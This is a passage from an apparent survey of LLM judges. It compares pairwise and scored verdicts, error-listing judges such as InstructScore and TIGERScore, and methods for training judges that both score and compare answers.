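If the second system also wins 75 of 100 comparisons with a third, the first leads the third by 2.20. The model then predicts that the first would win 90 of 100 comparisons with the third, even if the two never meet. With more systems, the results rarely fit together so neatly, and no set of strengths can reproduce verdicts that go round in a circle. A program therefore looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable, by maximising

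Σ wᵢⱼ log σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) explains that Bradley-Terry estimates the strengths of all the systems together, so it can recover a common scale from a fraction of the possible pairs. Counting wins is simpler, but it rewards a system for facing weak opponents.

Combining many verdicts can make a mediocre judge useful. Wang and colleagues built PandaLM to choose training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The 7-billion-parameter version often disagreed with people on single cases, but they used it to search 80 combinations of settings for each of five base models. It compared combinations within four groups of 20, then compared the four winners. Human evaluators judged the resulting models on 170 requests against models trained with the standard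 settings of the time. On average, the models trained with PandaLM's choices won 79.8 times, lost 25.2 times and tied the rest.

### The case for comparison

The main argument for comparison is that it separates answers that get the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a scoring judge used only about 20 values and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs. Comparing the same pairs almost always produced a winner and recovered distinctions lost in the scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found that comparison was more accurate than scoring for both judges it tested, with a larger gap for the stronger judge. That judge gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs it scored were ties. Averaged scores also break many ties, so these results show an advantage only over emitted scores.

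In *To Reason or to Fabricate*, Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) wanted a small judge that could reward sound reasoning while another model trained on mathematical and medical problems. A model sometimes recalls a correct answer it has memorised and invents a justification for it. To produce examples of this fault, they told the model the answer in advance and collected the solutions it wrote. They then compared each normal solution with eight of these "hinted" ones and scored it by the share of comparisons it won.

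Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the labels treated as correct. The table shows how three small models did as judges. AUROC is the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen good solution scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 50. Precision@1 is how often the top-ranked solution is good.

| Judge | Scoring: accuracy | Comparison: AUROC | Comparison: precision@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
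| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.9 | 73.2 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2 | 78.4 | 84.7 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that small models are close to chance when they score solutions and much steadier when they compare them. The design supports only part of that conclusion. Accuracy depends on the cutoff between good and bad, while AUROC depends only on how the solutions are ranked, so a judge that gave every solution a high score could have poor accuracy and still rank them well. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which comparison's advantage over scoring came from the placement of the scores and disappeared after recalibration. Each comparison score also combines eight comparisons with solutions designed to be poor, which is far more help than a scoring judge gets from a single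 solution.

Their training results suggest that the hinted solutions matter more than comparison itself. After training on mathematics, a model rewarded with hinted comparisons averaged 55.5% on five tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which had no judge, reached 54.0%. Direct comparisons between the model's own solutions gave 53.4%, and scoring gave 52.8%. The four methods ranked in the same order in medicine.

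An older experiment contrasts the two formats more cleanly because it uses the same measure for both. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* reports that Raina and Gales (2024) estimated the difficulty of 658 reading questions. Comparisons by ChatGPT-3.5 had a Spearman correlation of 0.404 with the true difficulty, compared with 0.183 for absolute ratings.

### The case against comparison

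A judge that detects small differences may also detect differences that should not count. If the criterion is factual accuracy, Answer B's compliment and travel tip are irrelevant, but they are easy to notice when Answer A has neither. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) calls such appealing but irrelevant features distractors.

Tripathi and colleagues tested four judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, with answers from six models. Each judge first chose between two answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more polite, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any errors. The table shows how often the rewritten answer then won, averaged over the three kinds of rewriting. They ran every comparison in both orders, so position bias does not explain the difference.

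| Judge | Comparison | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

Overall, the preference flipped in about 35% of comparisons and 9% of cases with absolute scores. Larger models were no less prone to these flips than smaller ones.

Two features of the design make the gap harder to interpret. MT-Bench questions have no single correct verdict, so a judge may have had a legitimate reason to prefer a clearer or more polite answer. Ties also lower the flip count for scoring judges, because a flip counts only if the rewritten answer wins. If the distractor moves the scores from 5 and 4 to 5 and 5, it has changed the result, but the experiment records no flip.

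A second experiment deals with much of this. Tripathi and colleagues wrote requests with three formatting rules, such as a set number of paragraphs or a required keyword, and used a program to check whether each answer followed them. When both answers followed every rule, the correct verdict was a tie. Scoring judges gave equal scores in 85–93% of these cases. Comparing judges declared a tie in only 2–7%, even though the instructions allowed ties, and tended to choose the answer with the distractor.

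The researchers then paired an answer that followed all the rules with one that broke some of them. Judges usually identified the better answer in both formats. After a rewrite made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate if that answer had broken only one or two rules, while the accuracy of scoring hardly changed. So scoring judges could notice differences between answers and still resist the assertive tone, at least for rules that a program can check.

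Distractors can also change a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose far in the ranking based on comparisons. The ranking based on scores changed much less.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two sets of results are compatible. Lin and colleagues compared solutions with hinted ones that were usually worse, so any difference the judge magnified was likely to be a real fault. In the distractor experiments, the most visible difference was often one that the judge should have ignored. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate speech, shows the same sensitivity in a single judge. Adding a second of silence to each end of a clip barely changed the scores from the judge UniSRM, but in direct comparisons its preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069. That sensitivity is useful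 only if the silence matters to the listener.

Lin et al. and Tripathi et al. both tested prompted general-purpose models rather than fine-tuned judges, so their figures do not show how PandaLM or JudgeLM would behave. Fine-tuning could teach a judge to ignore a distractor, or it could reinforce the teacher model's bias toward confident prose.

*J1* (2025) provides some direct evidence from trained judges. It describes separate scoring and comparing versions, both trained by reinforcement learning. The comparing version saw both orders of the answers in training and was rewarded for consistency, but the scoring version was still more accurate when a verdict had to be right in both orders to count. This rule penalises a comparing judge when its verdict changes with the order, and a scoring judge when it gives both answers the same score. The result favours scoring, but it comes from one family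 of judges and doesn't cover distractors.

### Why some inconsistencies cost little

Brocai and Becker argue that the usual tests exaggerate the harm of inconsistent verdicts when the goal is a ranking. Their argument follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If two texts differ in strength by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by

log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ

The better text should win 52% of the time if Δ is 0.1 and 95% of the time if Δ is 3. A reversed verdict changes the log-likelihood by Δ. An ordinary consistency rate counts all reversals equally, although reversals between near-equal texts are expected and tend to cancel out, while reversals between texts of very different quality are strong evidence of error.

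They first tested this with simulated judges that all matched human verdicts in exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The more errors fell on distant pairs, the worse the final ranking became.

The next experiment used six real judges, all prompted general-purpose models. Each judge compared pairs drawn from 200 school texts that teachers had already ranked by readability. The table gives each judge's consistency for all pairs, for the quarter of pairs closest in readability and for the quarter furthest apart. The last column is the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the teachers'.

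| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Gemma 3 4B, the extreme case, changed its verdict in 78% of pairs, but its ranking was nearly as good as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which changed its verdict in 22%. Gemma 3 12B produced the best ranking despite below-average consistency on close pairs.

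Across these judges and two datasets, the second a set of 200 student essays, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.897 with ranking quality. The correlation was 0.245 for close pairs and 0.559 for all pairs, and neither was statistically significant. However, the 12 combinations of judge and dataset may be too few to detect a moderate correlation. Both datasets also come from education, and the essay scores run only from 1 to 6, which makes small differences in quality hard to measure.

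The argument applies to rankings built from many comparisons, where errors can cancel out. A developer who uses each verdict to choose between two answers from the same model has few other verdicts to offset an error, and those answers are often close in quality. Brocai and Becker also accept that close pairs will matter more as people use judges to rank leading models that perform almost equally well.

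It also matters whether the errors on close pairs are random. Judging each pair in both orders cancels a preference for a position, but not a preference for an assertive tone. If one system always writes assertively, such a judge will tend to favor it in close comparisons, and adding more of them will not correct the ranking. The three models that climbed the leaderboard in the distractor experiment gained from this kind of error.

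## Judges that list errors

A judge that performs error analysis would mark the year in Answer B as an error, whereas a low score or a lost comparison doesn't show what is wrong. A program could then turn the judge's list of errors into a score. The format comes from translation, where reviewers mark the mistakes in a text before grading it, and so does most of the evidence about it.

### How MQM turns errors into a score

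Most of these judges follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), a paper on finding errors in Arabic translations, describes MQM as an extensible vocabulary of error types for both human and machine translation. A reviewer who uses it works in four steps:

1. Mark the span, the exact stretch of text that is wrong.
2. Name the type of error, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar.
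3. Grade the error as major or minor.
4. Subtract a penalty for each error.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, give the standard weights. A major error costs 5 points, a minor error 1 and a punctuation error 0.1, so

score = −(5 × major + 1 × minor + 0.1 × punctuation)

Answer A scores 0, and Answer B scores −5 because its wrong year counts as a major error. Any reviewer who knows the date would mark that error. A stricter reviewer might also mark the compliment and the travel tip as minor errors, lowering the score to −7, if the scheme has an error type for irrelevant material.

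### InstructScore: learning from planted errors

In *INSTRUCTSCORE*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write MQM-style reports without using any human ratings. They gave GPT-4 a correct sentence and told it to add, for example, two major errors of given types. GPT-4 returned a faulty version, the location of each error and an explanation. It also paraphrased the correct sentence, and the paraphrase became the reference. Without the paraphrase, every difference between the faulty sentence and the reference would have been an error, and the judge could have learned to flag any change of wording. The researchers trained four versions of the judge for different kinds of task, each on 10,000 pairs of texts.

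InstructScore's report gives the number of errors, followed by each error's type, severity, location and explanation. A major error subtracts 5 points and a minor one subtracts 1, with at most five errors per sentence, so the lowest possible score is −25.

InstructScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.403 and a Pearson correlation of 0.519 with human scores on Chinese-to-English translations from WMT 2022, a machine translation conference. GPT-4, prompted to give a score, reached 0.382 and 0.374. COMET-22, a metric trained on human ratings, did better than both, with 0.428 and 0.585. InstructScore was weaker on translations into German, where it did worse than GPT-3.5.

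The first version of the judge made mistakes. In one report, it quoted "whole family loves reading" as an error in a translation, but the phrase appeared only in the reference. Xu and colleagues sorted such failures into ten kinds. Six affect a single field of an entry, and four invalidate the whole entry, as when the supposed error is not an error.

To reduce them, the researchers ran the judge on real machine output and sampled several reports for each text. GPT-4 checked each report by answering a series of simple questions, and the report's score was the share of its fields that were correct. A report that lists four errors has 16 fields, four per error. An invalid entry loses all four of its fields, so a report with one invalid entry and one wrong field elsewhere scores 11 out of 16. They then trained the judge on the highest-scoring report for each text.

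Three people compared the judge's reports before and after this refinement. Precision, the share of the reported fields that were correct, rose from 77.8% to 89.4%. Recall, the share of the fields the judge should have reported that it got right, rose from 82.4% to 85.6%. The correlations with human scores barely changed, with Kendall going from 0.404 to 0.403 and Pearson from 0.515 to 0.519. A good correlation is therefore weak evidence that the listed errors are real.

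### TIGERScore: no reference and a sliding penalty

InstructScore needs a reference answer, while TIGERScore works from the instruction, any accompanying context and the text being judged. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TIGERScore*, fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 42,484 examples, fewer than the 48,000 given in the earlier survey table. The examples cover six kinds of task, including summarisation, translation, mathematics and general instructions.

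Some of the faulty texts came from more than 50 real systems, and GPT-4 wrote others with deliberate errors. The judge trained on both had an average correlation with the ratings about 20% higher than with real outputs only and 31% higher than with GPT-4's texts only.

GPT-4 also wrote the error analyses, and it had a reference answer for the real outputs. TIGERScore would not have one, so Jiang and colleagues discarded explanations that relied on the reference. They also removed entries with mismatched locations or illogical severities. These checks cut about 35% of the data, and a further check by GPT-4 cut about 15%.

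Each listed error has a location, an aspect such as accuracy or coherence, an explanation with a suggested correction, and a penalty between 0.5 and 5 points. For Answer B, the location might be "1899", the aspect "accuracy", the correction "change the year to 1889" and the penalty −4. The final score is the sum of the penalties. A penalty on this scale can distinguish a date that is off by ten years from one that is off by a century, whereas MQM would probably grade both as major.

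The table shows Kendall correlations from Jiang and colleagues' tests.

| Judge | Summaries | Translation | Mathematics | Stories | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGERScore (13B) | 0.313 | 0.365 | 0.216 | 0.353 | 0.337 |
| InstructScore | 0.209 | 0.404 | −0.039 | 0.135 | 0.187 |
| COMET-22 | 0.250 | 0.428 | −0.045 | 0.275 | 0.250 |
| GPT-4, prompted for scores | 0.293 | 0.354 | 0.466 | 0.257 | 0.364 |

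TIGERScore comes close to GPT-4 on average and beats it on three of the four tasks shown, but is far behind in mathematics. InstructScore and COMET-22 do best on translation and have no useful correlation in mathematics. The average slightly overstates TIGERScore's performance, because GPT-4 produced both the ratings for one task, long-form question answering, and the analyses used to train TIGERScore.

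### Shepherd: faults without a form

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), a different team from PandaLM's, trained Shepherd at Meta, a 7-billion-parameter model that criticises answers in ordinary prose. It points out faults and suggests improvements, but it doesn't have to give each error's span, type or severity.

Much of its training data came from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where users comment on one another's answers. The researchers selected critiques by their votes, and also looked for answers that were edited by their writers after the criticism. The 1,317 human-written examples in the survey table are a separate, cleaner set. In one, someone asks for home-made clay and the answer lists "baking power". The critic explains that the writer probably meant baking powder, but the recipe needs baking soda.

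The annotators used a fixed list of error types. Wang and colleagues then joined the annotators' comments into paragraphs with words such as "Firstly" and "Secondly", so Shepherd was trained on the comments without their original structure.

Shepherd writes its critiques in prose and gives no penalties to add up, so ranking answers with it takes another step to turn each critique into a verdict. The researchers had people and GPT-4 rate each critique from 1 to 7, and a critique could get 4 or more only if it was right about whether the answer was correct. In the human evaluation, Shepherd beat two other 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and SelFee, and roughly tied with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was better at judging whether the answer was correct, which matters more than the quality of the advice when the critique is used as a verdict.

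### Invented and missed errors

Jiang and colleagues asked experts to check 350 of TIGERScore's analyses, 50 for each task. The analyses listed 459 errors, and the experts found problems with the explanations of 164 of them (36%). The experts also rated how much each analysis had overlooked, and 103 of the 350 fell in the lower half of that scale.

Of the 350 analyses, 70.8% got an overall rating of at least 3 out of 5, and the paper's abstract reports this figure as the accuracy of the explanations. Only 178, about half, got a 4 or 5. GPT-4 was more lenient than the experts. In a smaller test, it judged about 89% of the analyses to be free of invented or factually wrong content.

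A second check was to run TIGERScore on reference answers, which should contain no errors. The larger model gave a perfect score of 0 to 94.5% of the references for long-form questions, but only to 46% of the stories, 25% of the mathematical solutions and 21% of the translations. Most deductions on translations were small, and the share rises to 84% if a one-point deduction counts as a pass. In mathematics it stays at 25%, so when the judge wrongly reported an error there, it also rated the error as serious.

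Some of these deductions may be fair, because reference translations can be poor. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the English-to-Russian references ranked between ninth and eleventh out of 19 in the task's human evaluation.

A judge can also miss an error that affects the whole text. Almaghout and colleagues looked at translations that were supposed to be in Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human reviewers gave the ones in Modern Standard Arabic zero. Four prompted judges gave them high scores because the meaning was right, although the instructions told the judges to give zero for the wrong language or variant. Each sentence was acceptable on its own, so the judges had no local mistake to find.

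### What the total leaves out

Adding up penalties makes the score depend on length. A 40-sentence translation with one minor error per sentence scores −40, while Answer B, a three-sentence reply with a false date, scores −5. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a judge may describe a short, completely wrong answer as a single error.

Human MQM scores used to stop at 25 penalty points. Recent WMT test data uses document-length passages, and their totals have no cap. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, therefore removed the cap from their scoring model. Dividing the total by the number of words would make long and short texts easier to compare, but adding more travel tips to Answer B could then improve its score.

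An omission has no span in the text to mark. If an answer gave the year of completion but left out the height, the judge would have to point to the unanswered part of the request. In translation, reviewers can mark the omitted words in the source text, but the WMT25 error-detection task didn't count errors marked there.

A list of errors doesn't record a text's strengths either. The best possible score is 0, so a dull story and an original one get the same score if neither contains a mistake. TIGERScore's correlation of 0.353 on stories shows that counting errors can still separate good stories from bad ones, probably because the weaker stories in that test had obvious errors. The limit matters more as texts improve. Almaghout and colleagues observe that the ranking of the best translation systems increasingly depends on minor errors, which are the ones reviewers and judges agree on least.

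### Whether the spans match human annotation

Suppose a judge overlooks the false date in Answer B and marks the correct height, "330 metres", as a major error. The judge's total is −5, the same as the human reviewer's, even though its only entry is wrong. To check whether a judge finds the right errors, researchers have to compare the spans it marks with those the reviewer marked.

The WMT25 task did this character by character. If the reviewer marks "1899" and the judge marks "in 1899", four of the judge's seven characters are correct, so precision is 4/7. The judge has marked all four of the reviewer's characters, so recall is 4/4. F1, which combines the two, is 2 × 4 / (7 + 4) = 0.73. Characters with the wrong severity get half credit, so if the judge wrongly graded the date as minor, F1 would fall to 0.36.

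The task covered 16 language pairs. For 14 of them, reviewers used Error Span Annotation, a simpler scheme that has severities but no error types and lets the reviewer set the final score directly. The systems included:

- **xCOMET-XXL**, a model trained on MQM data that labels the words of the translation itself;
- **GemSpanEval**, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that Juraska and colleagues fine-tuned to write a list of errors;
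- **AutoLQA**, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini;
- **AIP**, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning models without fine-tuning them.

The results in the table are percentages. The scores in the first three columns are calculated over all the text in a language pair at once, and the last column is the average F1 across separate passages.

| Source of the spans | Precision | Recall | F1, pooled | F1, by passage |
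|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval | 27.7 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 21.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 16.1 |
| AIP | 9.8 | 20.2 | 11.6 | 30.3 |
| AutoLQA | 15.6 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 15.9 |
| Second human reviewer | 39.5 | 40.9 | 40.0 | 67.5 |

The last row shows the average over the 14 language pairs that had a second reviewer. Lavie and colleagues report higher averages for that reviewer (47.5 and 71.6), which don't match their results for the individual pairs.

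The fine-tuned judges missed roughly nine-tenths of the marked text. GemSpanEval had the highest pooled F1, but the prompted system, AIP, was well ahead when every passage counted equally. The gap between people and judges varies with the language. On translations into Maasai, where reviewers often marked an entire passage as wrong, the second reviewer's F1 was 93. On translations into Japanese, the second reviewer's F1 was only 12 and AIP's was 10.

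A judge's mistakes matter less when its scores are averaged over many texts. AutoLQA had the lowest pooled F1 for error spans, yet in the score-prediction part of the shared task it reached 0.707 on a measure of how well a judge ranks translation systems. A control model that never saw the translations got 0.509.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges' error spans and totals on the same 600 English-to-Russian translations, two for each source text. Professional linguists supplied the correct spans. Ranking accuracy is how often the judge's totals rank the same translation higher as the linguists' totals do.

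| Source of the spans | Precision | Recall | F1 | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another professional linguist | 44.3 | 46.8 | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| WMT's own annotators | 61.9 | 12.3 | 20.6 | 42.7 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 36.4 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with human ESA guidelines | 54.8 | 27.0 | 36.2 | 53.7 |
| ORBIT-MC | 45.8 | 60.3 | 52.1 | 69.3 |

GPT-5.4 found the errors more accurately than xCOMET-XXL but ranked the translations less accurately. ORBIT-MC, which merges the error lists of three prompted models, marked error spans better than the other linguist but still lost on ranking. Marking spans more accurately doesn't guarantee more accurate total scores, just as InstructScore's better reports didn't raise its correlation.

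In the table, WMT's annotators marked only 12.3% of the errors that the linguists marked, and 26.6% of the serious ones. If the WMT25 labels are equally incomplete, a judge that finds a real error loses precision whenever the annotator overlooked it. The judges' low scores in the shared task would then partly reflect the labels, though this wouldn't explain why a second reviewer usually did so much better than the judges.

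### Why fine-tuning has gained so little

Incomplete labels are a problem for training as well. Juraska and colleagues found that GemSpanEval and xCOMET-XXL had almost the same average F1 on data from 2024 (20.3 and 20.5). On Japanese-to-Chinese translations, Gemma 3 scored 28.4 before fine-tuning and 25.3 after it. Even adding those test annotations to the training data raised F1 on them to only 37.1. The researchers attribute the difficulty to reviewers, whose habits vary greatly between years and languages.

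*North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, describes a similar setback. Training on human error labels alone barely improved on the baseline, possibly because the labels were inconsistent, so the developers switched to training on annotations from a strong judge.

Judges that write their error lists also have trouble locating the errors. In Almaghout and colleagues' tests, at least 80% of the character positions that the prompted models gave did not match the text they quoted. Searching for the quoted text solves this only if that text occurs once. The word "the" occurs twice in Answer B, and in one set of German translations 21% of the marked errors had the same ambiguity. GemSpanEval adds neighbouring words to its quotation until the passage is unique. The extra context hardly changed F1, because ambiguous errors are usually short, but an editor still needs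 it to know which word to correct.

WMT made error detection and span annotation the first task of its 2026 evaluation. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the human data for that year's translation task contains 561,481 error spans, each graded major or minor but not labelled by error type. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a prompted system that produces a single list of errors and uses it to derive the spans, the score and the decision on whether a passage is error-free. One invented error in a correct passage can therefore make all three wrong.

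## Judges that return more than one kind of verdict

A developer needs scores to reject bad answers, and then comparisons to choose the best of the rest. Training a judge for one format can make it worse at the other. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) found in *Prometheus 2* that training the open model Mixtral-8x7B on scores alone lowered its accuracy in comparisons from 74.6% to 64.4%.

The most direct way to train a judge that both scores and compares is to mix scoring and comparison cases in one training set, with a separate template for each format. The model learns to write a score after one template and a winner after the other. Auto-J, an early judge, learned both formats this way. Developers can also train one judge on each format and average the two models' weights. With either method, they can derive the comparison cases from the scoring data, so they don't have to collect a second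 set of verdicts.

### Averaging the weights of two judges

Kim and colleagues began with the training data of the original Prometheus, which has 20,000 requests with five answers each, scored from 1 to 5. The five answers to each request make ten pairs, which gave 200,000 comparisons in total, and the answer with the higher score won each one. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote a new critique that discussed the two answers together.

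The researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on the scores and another on the comparisons. They then merged the two judges by averaging their weights:

θ = α · θₛ + (1 − α) · θ꜀

Here θₛ stands for the weights of the scoring judge, θ꜀ for those of the comparing judge, and α for the scoring judge's share of the average. If a weight is 0.8 in the scoring judge and 0.4 in the comparing judge, an α of 0.5 gives a merged weight of 0.6. The released models use a variant called DARE, which randomly drops some of each judge's changes from fine-tuning and scales up the rest, but it did little better than plain averaging.

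The table compares merging with the alternatives. Scoring is measured by the average Pearson correlation with GPT-4's scores on three tests, and comparison by the average agreement with people on three other tests.

| Training | Mistral-7B: scoring | Mistral-7B: comparison | Mixtral-8x7B: scoring | Mixtral-8x7B: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Scores only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
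| Comparisons only | not tested | 72.6% | not tested | 75.4% |
| Both in one training run | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Two judges, merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Joint training, with both formats in one run, made both models worse at scoring than training on scores alone, while merging made them better. Merging's advantage in comparisons is clear only for the larger model. On one of the three comparison tests, the merged 7-billion-parameter judge was well behind the jointly trained one (74.7% against 80.1%). The 0.624 average may be slightly too high, because the paper elsewhere gives a lower figure for one of the three scoring tests, which would reduce the average to 0.610.

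Averaging any two models can cancel some of their errors, so Kim and colleagues tested whether this explained the gain from merging a scoring judge with a comparing judge. When they merged two scoring judges trained with different random seeds, the correlation fell from 0.539 to 0.517. Merging two comparing judges also lowered accuracy slightly. The gain therefore seems to come from combining the two formats, though the researchers could not explain why averaging combines them better than joint training does.

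They also varied α and found that scoring was best at 0.5 and comparison at 0.3. They interpret this as a sign that learning to compare helps a judge's scoring more than learning to score helps its comparisons.

### Building pairs around a single difference

Zangooei and colleagues, who trained small judges for yes-or-no criteria, reached the opposite conclusion about joint training. Their method, Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation, starts from a labeled answer. For example, Answer B fails on factual correctness because the year 1899 is wrong. A second model writes a version that should pass, ideally by changing only the year. The two versions then form a comparison case, which the new version should win because of its date.

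In their pipeline, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the new answer and DeepSeek-R1 checks the pair in both orders. If either verdict is wrong, DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrites the answer, up to a set number of attempts. The judge then trains on the original scoring cases and on both orders of every accepted pair. After training, it judges only one answer at a time.

The researchers support joint training with a mathematical argument. Near its minimum, each format's training loss has a curvature H, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. If w is the share of scoring cases, joint training settles approximately at

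θ = (wHₛ + (1 − w)H꜀)⁻¹ (wHₛθₛ + (1 − w)H꜀θ꜀)

A single weight might have a best value of 1 for scoring and 0 for comparison, with equal numbers of scoring and comparison cases. If the curvature is 9 for scoring and 1 for comparison, joint training sets the weight to 9/10 = 0.9, close to the best value for scoring. Merging with α = 0.5 sets it to 0.5 whatever the curvatures are. When the curvatures are equal, joint training also gives 0.5.

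Across six criteria, the average macro-F1 was 87.9 for judges trained on scores alone and 90.4 for jointly trained ones. Merged judges averaged 86.6, even with the best of three merging weights chosen for each criterion. Jointly trained judges scored highest on all six, with the largest gain in detecting hallucinations (94.9 to 99.6) and the smallest in detecting harmful content (88.6 to 89.6).

### Does joint training beat merging?

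The result holds for judges that only score. Zangooei and colleagues did not test whether their jointly trained judges could still compare answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to build a judge that does both. They trained each judge once, so the ten runs behind each figure measure how much that judge's output varies but not how much the results would change if it were trained again.

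Merging was also at a disadvantage here because the comparison-only judges were poor at scoring. They averaged 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5. The merged average was 81.3 when the scoring judge's share was 0.25, 83.4 at 0.5 and 86.6 at 0.75, so a share closer to 1 might have raised it further.

They explain the conflict with Prometheus 2 by saying that its scoring and comparison data came from separate collections, which favours merging. But Kim and colleagues made their pairs from answers they had already scored, so the two datasets shared requests, criteria and answers. A more plausible explanation is that the answers in those pairs could differ in many ways at once, while those in the new pairs are supposed to differ only on the criterion.

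Even that is only partly true of the new pairs. In the paper's worked example, a user asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original answer gives brief instructions, and the replacement refuses, explains why and offers advice on protecting one's belongings. The two answers differ in length, tone and subject as well as safety.

The researchers also could have added the rewritten answers to the training data as ordinary scoring cases, since their labels are known, but they did not test this. The 2.5-point gain could therefore come from training on more answers rather than from comparing them.

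### SFR-Judge: three formats in one model

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Prometheus 2 can only score answers on a five-point scale or choose between two answers, and cannot work through a checklist. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of judges called SFR-Judge to score answers, compare them, and classify them by whether they meet a stated requirement.

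They mixed the tasks in a single training set of 680,000 preference pairs. Llama-3.1-70B sampled 20 evaluations for each case. In 70% of the pairs, the judge learned to prefer a critique with the right verdict over one with the wrong verdict. Another 15% contained only verdicts, because a verdict's few tokens have little influence on training when a long critique surrounds them. The remaining 15% reversed the task by giving the judge an evaluation and having it reconstruct the answer described.

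The table gives the average results on seven comparison tests, four scoring tests and two classification tests.

| Judge | Comparison: accuracy | Scoring: Pearson's r | Classification: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge (8B) | 80.9% | 0.68 | 85.4% |
| SFR-Judge (12B) | 81.5% | 0.70 | 84.1% |
| SFR-Judge (70B) | 84.3% | 0.76 | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 0.75 | 85.5% |
| Self-Taught (70B) | 82.3% | not tested | not tested |
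| Themis (8B) | not tested | 0.62 | 49.3% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 69.0% | 0.58 | 43.6% |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 69.9% | 0.63 | 77.8% |

The largest SFR-Judge beat Self-Taught, a judge specialized in comparison, and all three sizes beat Themis, which is specialized in scoring. Size mattered most for scoring and hardly at all for classification. The comparison figures are somewhat high because, on six of the seven tests, the researchers ran each judge with the two responses in both orders and reported the better result.

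Themis and the smaller Prometheus 2 did badly at classification, even though the judge sees one answer, as in scoring. Neither was trained to reply "yes" or "no". A judge that can score an answer evidently can't always answer a simpler question about it.

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the judge with parts of the training left out. Without the verdict-only examples, the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy in comparisons fell from 80.9% to 76.3%. Removing the reconstruction task instead lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 80.3% but raised the scoring correlation from 0.68 to 0.70. They trained every version on all three formats, so the experiment does not show whether learning one format improved another.

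### Whether the formats agree

A judge can do well in both formats and still contradict itself. If it is right on 80% of pairs whether it scores or compares, but makes its mistakes on different pairs, its scores and comparisons could conflict on as many as 40% of pairs.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to reduce such contradictions. In the last stage of training, the model evaluates the same answers in both formats several times and earns a higher reward when the verdicts agree. The finished 8-billion-parameter judge gave consistent verdicts across the two formats on 65.5% of pairs, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from and 52.9% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. For about a third of pairs, the verdict still depended on the format, even though the test cases came from the same pipeline as the training data.

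Rewarding agreement doesn't seem to have made the judge consistently wrong, since including the last stage raised its agreement with people on PandaLM's test set from 74.5% to 76.8%.

### Conflicts, cycles and ties

TrustJudge, by Wang and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency. The first is a conflict between scores and comparisons, as when Answer A scores 3 and Answer B scores 4, but A wins the direct comparison. This kind also includes cases where one format gives a tie and the other a winner.

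The second kind occurs within comparisons. A judge may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which leaves no best answer. Or it may rate A and B equal and B and C equal, yet rank A above C.

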